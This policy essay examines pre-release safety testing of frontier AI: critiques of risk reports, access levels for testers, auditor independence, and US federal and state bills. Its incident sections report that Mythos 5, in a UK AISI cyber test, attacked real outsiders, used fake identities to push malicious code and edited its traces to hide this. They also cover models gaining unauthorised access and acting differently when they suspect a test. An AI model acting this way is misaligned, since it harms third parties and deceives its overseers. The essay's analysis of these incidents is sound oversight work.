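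4. If such misalignment existed anyway, safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

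Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Roughly, the risk is the chance that a model is misaligned, times the chance that it is then able to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. With invented figures of 20%, 2% and 50%, the risk is 0.2%. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two figures stay the same, the risk rises to 4%. A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited ability therefore has to be checked again for every more capable model.

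Anthropic itself acknowledged, among the report's limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. Jurkovic and colleagues called METR's review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Whether these models would pass a legal test depends on who has to prove what. Based on METR's findings, they would pass if the law barred release only when the evidence showed a high risk, but they could fail if it required the developer to show that the risk was low.

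METR had similar doubts about another danger, that AI could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. In November, with much fuller access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

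### Whether biology tests would catch a sudden jump

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model on research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

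In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He expected someone to find a way around the failures that hold these models back one day, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

An example shows why he might be right. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 95% of the time but at the fifth only 5% of the time. Its average score is 77%, yet it completes the whole project only 4% of the time. Then someone finds a tool that raises its success rate on the fifth step to 95%. The average rises modestly, from 77% to 95%, but the chance of completing the project rises from 4% to 77%.

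Anthropic's exercise did detect a large gain in time saved between two models, so the method can track gradual progress. Anthropic also conceded, in its August report's discussion of misalignment, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A rule could reduce the danger by making testers report every step separately and set the threshold before they see the results. It could also require a retest when a new tool removes the weakest point, even if the model hasn't changed.

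### The July 2026 incident

The UK AISI test that went wrong was meant to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two simulated computer networks and ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. To find the limits of what the models could do, they had left internet access on and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, which was common practice.

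In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

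This behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. It found that the behaviour had caused no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people had prevented harm by being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

UK AISI gave several causes for the behaviour. The task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to treat it as impossible within the intended scope. The agent had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The institute attributed only part of the behaviour to its own set-up, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

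Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same account of the settings and counts unsanctioned actions in nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI's researchers replayed the test in simulation to investigate whether the incident was a false alarm about the model, as it might seem given that safeguards were off and the target was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often assumed, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

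Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also mentioned being in a test more often. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the better result is misleading, because the models could still attack when they don't think they are being tested.

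### Containment, notice and liability

Other tests had already affected outsiders by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which the company discovered in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

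According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from that explanation. A configuration error can explain how a model reached a real network, but it can't fully explain what the model did there.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, and could resume most of its work. A two-month pause is manageable in a voluntary programme, but under pre-clearance, a pause at the only approved tester could hold up every release. The law therefore needs to provide for a backup tester or another way to proceed.

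As UK AISI (2026) concluded in its follow-up, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A testing rule could put that into terms like these:

> A tester may give a model internet access only if the tester records why the test requires it and limits what the model can reach. The tester must monitor every such run live and be able to stop it. If a model acts against anyone outside the test, the tester must notify the affected party, the developer and CAISI within 24 hours of discovering it, and search earlier runs for similar cases. The tester must compensate anyone the model harms, but may recover the cost from a developer that concealed a known fault.

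Each limit on internet access makes the test a little less like a real attack, and a false pass a little more likely. Testers can restore some realism by building copies of real services inside the closed network, at extra cost. The 24-hour deadline starts when testers discover an incident because they may not find it for months, as with the January case. The rule should also require testers to keep their transcripts so they can search them for incidents later.

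The compensation clause makes the tester pay for harm to outsiders even if it wasn't careless, because the tester controls the environment and the outsiders never agreed to take part. That could drive small testing firms out of business, so a legislature might require insurance, or cap what a firm owes and cover the rest from a public fund. If the tester is a government body such as CAISI, the law also has to let people sue it, since governments are often immune.

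### What a pass should count for

Better tests can fix leaks, weak elicitation and tasks that are too easy. Repeated tests can catch changes after release, but they help less if the same cause misleads the tester every time. Suppose a test misses 10% of dangerous models. A second, independent test cuts the figure to 1% if the misses are due to chance, but the figure stays near 10% if the models pass because they detect the test, since they will probably detect the next one too.

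Monitoring after release provides evidence from real use, which no test can fully imitate. But it may detect harm only after someone has suffered it, and it doesn't work for models with published weights. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misconduct are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

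These weaknesses are a stronger argument against relying on a pass than against requiring a test. The July test was badly contained, yet it revealed conduct that UK AISI had not anticipated. A bad result that holds up after checks for a false alarm gives a regulator good reason to act. A good result is weaker evidence, especially if the model identified the situation as a possible test, so it shouldn't release the developer from monitoring or automatically protect the developer in court if the model later does harm. Developers could fairly object that they would then gain little from testing thoroughly. A legislature could partly address this objection by letting courts treat a thorough, honestly reported test as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof.

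## Choosing who runs the tests and what access they get

A court that treats a thorough test as evidence of care will want to know who ran the test and what they could see. Under the sample rule, CAISI runs the tests. A legislature could instead leave testing to the developer, let the developer hire a contractor, or license private bodies and require developers to use one.

### Four possible testers

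| Tester | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | None | Nothing has to leave the company | Large | Lowest, and the developer pays |
| Contractor the developer picks | Often deep in one subject | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else next time | Rests on a contract | Small | The developer pays |
| Licensed private body | As good as the licence demands | Better, if the licence limits conflicts of interest | Rests on a contract and the fear of losing the licence | Mostly still to be built | The developer or a shared fund pays |
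| Government institute | Strong on a few dangers | Free of developers' money, but open to political pressure | Can use classified information | Limited by budgets and pay scales | Taxpayers pay |

Most testing falls in the first two rows. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models, but only with developers' agreement.

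Outside assessors don't always check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says they can confirm the developer's results, test the same conclusion by another method, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A virologist brought in for expertise may improve the testing a great deal without checking anyone's work. Hiring one would still satisfy a law that requires only "third-party involvement."

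A developer that picks its own assessor can also look for a lenient one. Suppose five firms do this work, and each independently has a 70% chance of failing a borderline model. The model has a 30% chance of passing if a regulator assigns one firm, but an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) if the developer can try all five and publish only the best result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. It also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could gain from more demand for audits, but these rules would restrict their own work.

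The voluntary accord that the White House reached with six companies in September 2026 has no such safeguards. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), who runs an audit firm and has an interest in stricter qualifications, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. A firm could therefore review controls that it had helped to design.

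A government institute avoids the problem of fees and can get access that developers might refuse a private firm. CAISI's agreements, for example, allow developers to give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A government institute's main difficulty is staffing, because it competes with AI companies for the same people. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary pay CAISI's scientists and engineers up to the Vice President's salary and would remove a limit of 15 on certain technical appointments at NIST.

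### Auditing the plan or testing the model

People use "audit" for two different jobs. In one, an auditor reads the developer's safety plan and checks whether the developer followed it. The other is stress testing, in which a tester tries to make the model do something dangerous.

Suppose a developer's plan promises to ask every new model 50 questions about biological weapons. If the developer asked all 50 and kept the records, it passes the audit, even if the questions were too easy to reveal anything. It fails if it forgot ten, even if the model is harmless.

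An audit can find problems that no model test would, such as security too weak to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding would lapse when those conditions change, for example when the developer releases a new version.

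Bogen (2025) warns in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Bogen's team at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence. They found that each method involves a trade-off between access and credibility. A developer's own team can see nearly everything, but outsiders have little reason to believe its findings. Hostile outsiders are more credible but usually see only the public product. A legislature can ease this trade-off by giving independent testers a legal right of access.

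### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They describe three depths of access to the model itself:

- **Black-box:** The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box:** The tester also sees some internals, such as the probability the model gave each token.
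- **White-box:** The tester sees all the internals and can train the model further.

Whether to remove the safeguards is a separate choice from whether to give black-box or white-box access. A tester with only black-box access can still use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the filters off. A developer can also give white-box access while keeping the weights on its own computers, by letting the tester run approved tools through an interface.

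The next table applies these distinctions to claims that a developer or regulator might want to make.

| What the tester gets | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | An ordinary user can get this harmful answer | The model lacks the ability that its refusals hide |
| The finished product, before release | These attacks beat the safeguards | No attack will beat them |
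| A version with safeguards off | The model can do this task | The model couldn't learn the task with a little more training |
| Some internals and the developer's own test results | The developer's reported score holds up | The developer has disclosed every bad result |
| All internals and the ability to retrain | A skilled team with a stated budget couldn't bring out the ability | Nobody ever could |
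| Internal documents and staff interviews | The developer followed its plan | The plan was good enough to find the danger |

Shallow access is often enough to show that a model is dangerous, because a tester needs to elicit dangerous behavior only once. Failing to find a danger with that access is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A rule that blocks release only when a tester finds a danger can therefore start with black-box access, though the tester will miss some dangers. If the rule requires the developer to demonstrate safety, testing needs deeper access.

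Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels, which they think match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice. The first, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. The second, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. They suggest the third, white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps and for cases where the release decision depends on the test result. The sample rule makes release depend on the result, so by their reasoning it should give CAISI the third level.

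Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and a tester who works for several companies may carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Some technical tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, let a tester analyse a model without seeing its confidential details, but they still require everyone involved to be online at once.

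The time testers get can matter as much as the depth of their access. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If four teams equally share a connection that allows 20 long runs an hour, each team gets five an hour. The 3,000 runs without a failure needed to put an upper bound of 0.1% on a failure rate would then take a team 25 days of continuous testing. Rules granting access should therefore specify the number of runs as well as the kind of model.

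Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. They recommend the first of their four AI Assurance Levels as a baseline and consider it the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues set the second level, which gives auditors more private information and a wider view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

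Auditors could not comply today with a law that required them to certify that a developer had hidden nothing. A narrower law could, for example, require the developer to give the tester a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, so that officials can later check whether the developer released the same model.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to any materials it reasonably needed to check whether the developer followed its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed this requirement, as well as audit requirements in bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care.

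The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis, cites a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. These groups had their own reasons to oppose audits, but their complaint about missing standards was accurate.

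New York's legislators also dropped outside assessment from the RAISE Act, probably partly because of the same objection. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that experience in other industries has already shown why such checks are necessary. One of its examples is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it.

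Illinois went the other way. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, and its signed report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and any material departures from it
- the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
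- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary.

Nothing in that list requires the auditor to prompt the model. SB 315 is stronger than SB 53 because an outsider checks compliance, but it doesn't require any stress testing beyond what the developer's own plan promises.

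The Illinois audit requirement closely resembles the one California dropped, so its wording probably doesn't explain why it survived. By the time Illinois voted, the politics had changed. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model a month earlier, and both it and OpenAI publicly supported the bill. Legislators also gave the audit industry until 2028 to prepare.

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI. The lack of AI standards is unlikely to make the law very restrictive, because an unfavorable audit doesn't itself block a release. The greater danger is that the most lenient auditor will set the standard.

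### California's register and the federal draft

California then tried to build the missing framework before requiring anyone to use it. Governor Newsom signed two linked bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private, government-recognized bodies that assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, IVOs will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess.

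A July version of SB 813 gave the work to a new seven-member commission. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge, with working groups to gather outside advice. TechNet, a trade association, had also warned that developers might face conflicting "best practices", because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes.

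The system is voluntary, so a careless developer can ignore it, but it may still help other states. The agency must certify IVOs by 1 January 2028, and Illinois's audits begin that year, so a developer looking for an Illinois auditor could start with California's list.

The draft Great American AI Act would go further than either state. It would require large frontier developers to undergo a review by a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that CAISI's director could order extra reviews, for instance after a serious incident. The draft would also bar states from regulating model development for three years, which would probably suspend the Illinois audits.

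The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would have an IVO check the developer's compliance and judge whether its plan and safeguards were adequate. To get a licence, the IVO would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it proposed to use and show that it was independent of the AI industry. This is closer to a stress test than the Illinois audit is, because an IVO could propose adversarial testing as part of its method. But the reviews would take place every six months, so a developer could release a model in March and have no IVO review until June.

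An IVO would have to assess whether safeguards were "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply because no test measures those benefits, and a developer could always predict enormous ones.

The director would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet that standard. This rule gives IVOs a reason to resist pressure from clients, but if read strictly, it would punish competent testers for ordinary error. An IVO whose method catches 90% of dangerous models has a 65% chance of missing at least one if it tests ten of them (1 − 0.9^10). It would be fairer to revoke a licence for negligence or for a miss rate well above that of other IVOs.

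### The $400,000 investigation

Even a capable and well-meaning tester can depend on the company it examines. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

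The credits don't show that METR softened its findings, and OpenAI's help may have made a much fuller investigation possible. But a tester that relies on a developer's gifts has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. If OpenAI declined to help next time, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less.

Funding from another source would solve only part of this problem, because OpenAI would still decide whether METR could use its unreleased models and records. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten the group's existence. Groups with that freedom usually have less access to developers' internal information.

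An investigator's model may miss misconduct by a related model if the whole model family tends to overlook or excuse that kind of misconduct. To check for this, the investigator could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, or have people read a random sample of the records that the first model cleared. If they read 300 and find no misconduct, they can estimate by the rule of three that less than about 1% of the cleared records contain missed cases.

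METR has been frank about the limits of its position. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations and should not be called audits. METR did this work under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose what it found. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2026 risk report, METR published its criticisms, but Anthropic could have vetoed them.

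Anthropic's policy proposals from June 2026 would remove that veto. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets and security information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer treated them. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one company. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would handle both accreditation and funding.

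Such a fund would not need to be large. Credits for all 18 or so models in CSIS's count would cost about $7 million, at $400,000 each. Staff would cost more, but the total would be small compared with what a frontier developer spends on training.

### Whether there are enough assessors

The trade groups' objection that a legislature can't make developers hire auditors who don't exist still stands. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) supports part of it, describing AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. If too few firms qualify to run a compulsory test, developers have to queue for it, and the test becomes restrictive for a reason unrelated to the model.

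The usual reply is that compulsory testing will create a supply of testers, as compulsory audits created a supply of auditors in American accounting. There are early signs of this. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute has joined with an AI insurance company to offer a combined check of business controls and AI agents, with new tests every quarter. But that product is for companies that use agents, and a firm that can run it may know nothing about virology.

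interface, a European think tank, doesn't rely on demand alone. It wants governments to build the market with grants and competitions, and to expand their own testing institutes at the same time. This is the more convincing version of the reply, because a legal duty guarantees customers for anyone who calls themselves an auditor, whether or not they are any good.

The size of the shortage also depends on how much testing is required. If all six companies in the White House accord counted as large frontier developers, the federal draft would require only 12 reviews a year, which a few good teams could manage. Deep tests of every new model, in several subjects and within days of each other, would need many more people.

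Rules on independence make the shortage of auditors worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for a developer, and a two-year cooling-off period would exclude them just as the first audits begin. A drafter could start with a six-month period and lengthen it as the profession grows. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several specialist groups share an audit, so that no single firm must cover everything.

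More assessors won't help if the law gives them the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is New York City's law on hiring-tool audits, which appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. Bogen says effective assessment needs clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific measures and money for independent oversight.

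For the sample rule, those conditions might look like this:

> CAISI must assign a licensed tester to each covered model and pay the tester from a fund that all covered developers pay into. The developer must provide the finished product, a version with its safeguards turned off, its own test results, and enough computing power to carry out the tester's published plan. The tester must try to produce the harms listed in this law, and report separately on whether the developer followed its safety plan. The tester may publish its findings without the developer's consent, but must leave out trade secrets and instructions for causing harm.

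If CAISI assigns the testers, companies cannot choose a lenient one, but officials gain the power to send a disfavoured company the harshest. Choosing at random from the testers qualified in the relevant subject would limit that power, provided there are at least two.

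## Setting the review deadline and the consequence of a bad result

Once CAISI has assigned a tester, the tester needs a deadline and the developer needs to know what a bad result would mean. The burden of proof connects these two clauses. Suppose the 30 days in the sample rule run out and the tester has nothing to report. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can launch because the government has no evidence. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it may also lack accepted evidence and have to wait.

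### Six consequences, from weakest to strongest

| Consequence of a bad result | Who has to prove what | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes it | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer launches and publishes later |
| The developer or tester notifies the government | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer launches and officials find out later |
| The developer must fix the fault | The tester shows the fault, and the developer shows the repair | The developer launches, because nobody has shown a fault |
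| A court stops the release | The government convinces a judge first | The developer launches, unless the judge orders a temporary halt |
| Officials block the release | Officials make a finding, which the developer can then challenge | The developer launches, unless officials act on other evidence |
| No release without approval | The developer convinces the authority | The developer waits |

A slow test delays a model's launch only if the rule requires approval before release. The fear that a review will outlast a model's commercial life is therefore mainly an objection to requiring approval, and a legislature can address it by choosing a weaker rule. But under a weaker rule, models will be released untested if the tester is slow.

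A court order and a power to block differ in who has to go to court. If officials need a court order and the hearing takes three weeks, people can use the model in the meantime. That may be tolerable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but if the company has published the weights, the order comes too late. If officials can block the release themselves, the developer has to sue, and a mistaken block can last as long as the lawsuit.

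The level of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose testers estimate a 30% chance that a model would substantially help a novice build a weapon. If the standard were "more likely than not", the model would be released whether the government had to prove danger or the developer had to prove safety. Blocking it would require a stricter standard, such as a 95% chance of safety. A legislature that moves the burden to developers without stating a level of proof may change less than either side expects.

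A duty to fix problems can also become a ban. A developer can repair a faulty filter in days, but if it plans to publish the model's weights and they contain dangerous knowledge, there may be no quick repair. The law should specify whether the developer may then offer the model in a restricted form, for example only through its own website.

### What the federal proposals would do

American proposals seldom combine compulsory testing with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes only the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines the blueprint provision by provision. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the blueprint would require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block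 a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, the developer could launch without penalty.

Khan grants that this prevents a single government censor from blocking a company's access to its users. But the rule would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest, and neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

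The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is stricter about participation. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10^26 FLOP. Developers could not deploy such a model unless they joined the programme and gave the department what it asked for, and fines would start at $1 million a day. But the ban applies to developers that refuse to cooperate, so one that cooperated would apparently comply even if the tests went badly or ran late. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, both senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

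The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no compulsory government test before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill relies on developers' own published risk assessments and periodic IVO reviews of the largest companies. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July as part of their Great American AI Act framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

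The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on that power. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Together, the two orders could hold a model back for 135 days without a renewal. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine, but wilful defiance would also be a crime.

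Under the bill, an IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could act only if the risk was imminent. If the IVO found that the risks outweighed the benefits but saw no imminent danger, it would recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The Commerce Department would write rules on when correction became compulsory.

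*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about incidents. Developers must report four kinds of incident, and three of them, such as the theft of model weights, need not involve any harm. But an emergency order requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials could therefore learn of many warning signs that they had no emergency power to act on.

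Senate negotiators discussed a broader power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) added that companies would have to demonstrate reasonable precautions, which would put at least part of the burden on developers. Stan reported that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests.

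The talks had stalled by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, then published a separate framework, without bill text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards, and that government and private testers would check models against them "continuously". A committee aide said that later negotiations would settle the enforcement mechanism, which could include civil or criminal penalties. Developers can't tell from the framework whether a bad result would delay a launch.

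Anthropic has proposed both a strong and a weak version of the government's power to stop a release. Its June 2026 plan, as Khan describes it, resembles aircraft certification, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. A draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would require the government to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that failed a test could therefore stay on the market unless officials also proved that the danger was imminent.

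According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress met several conditions. One condition is a law under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. The bill doesn't itself set up that review.

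| Proposal | What could stop a release | Who has to prove it | If the test is late | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Nothing | Nobody | The developer launches | Company proposal |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Refusal to take part in testing | The government | Apparently no bar on a developer that cooperates | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer launches | Introduced July 2026 |
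| Senate draft | A government block | Unsettled, but developers would have to show reasonable precautions | Unsettled | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Principles, no bill text |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court that finds imminent catastrophic risk | The government | The developer launches, unless officials have other evidence | Company draft |

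LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and OpenAI's blueprint would all override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can override California's disclosure law in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace it may take years to build. Congress could prevent that gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement is working.

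### "Unreasonable risk" and the alternatives

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", nearly the same phrase SB 1047 used. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, left out the ban, so nobody knows how courts would have read it.

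American courts sometimes judge whether a risk is reasonable by a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $20 million, and the possible harm is $10 billion. If the chance of preventing that harm is 1 in 100, the testing is worth $100 million and the developer should do it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the testing is worth $1 million and the developer can skip it. Present tests can't reliably tell those two cases apart.

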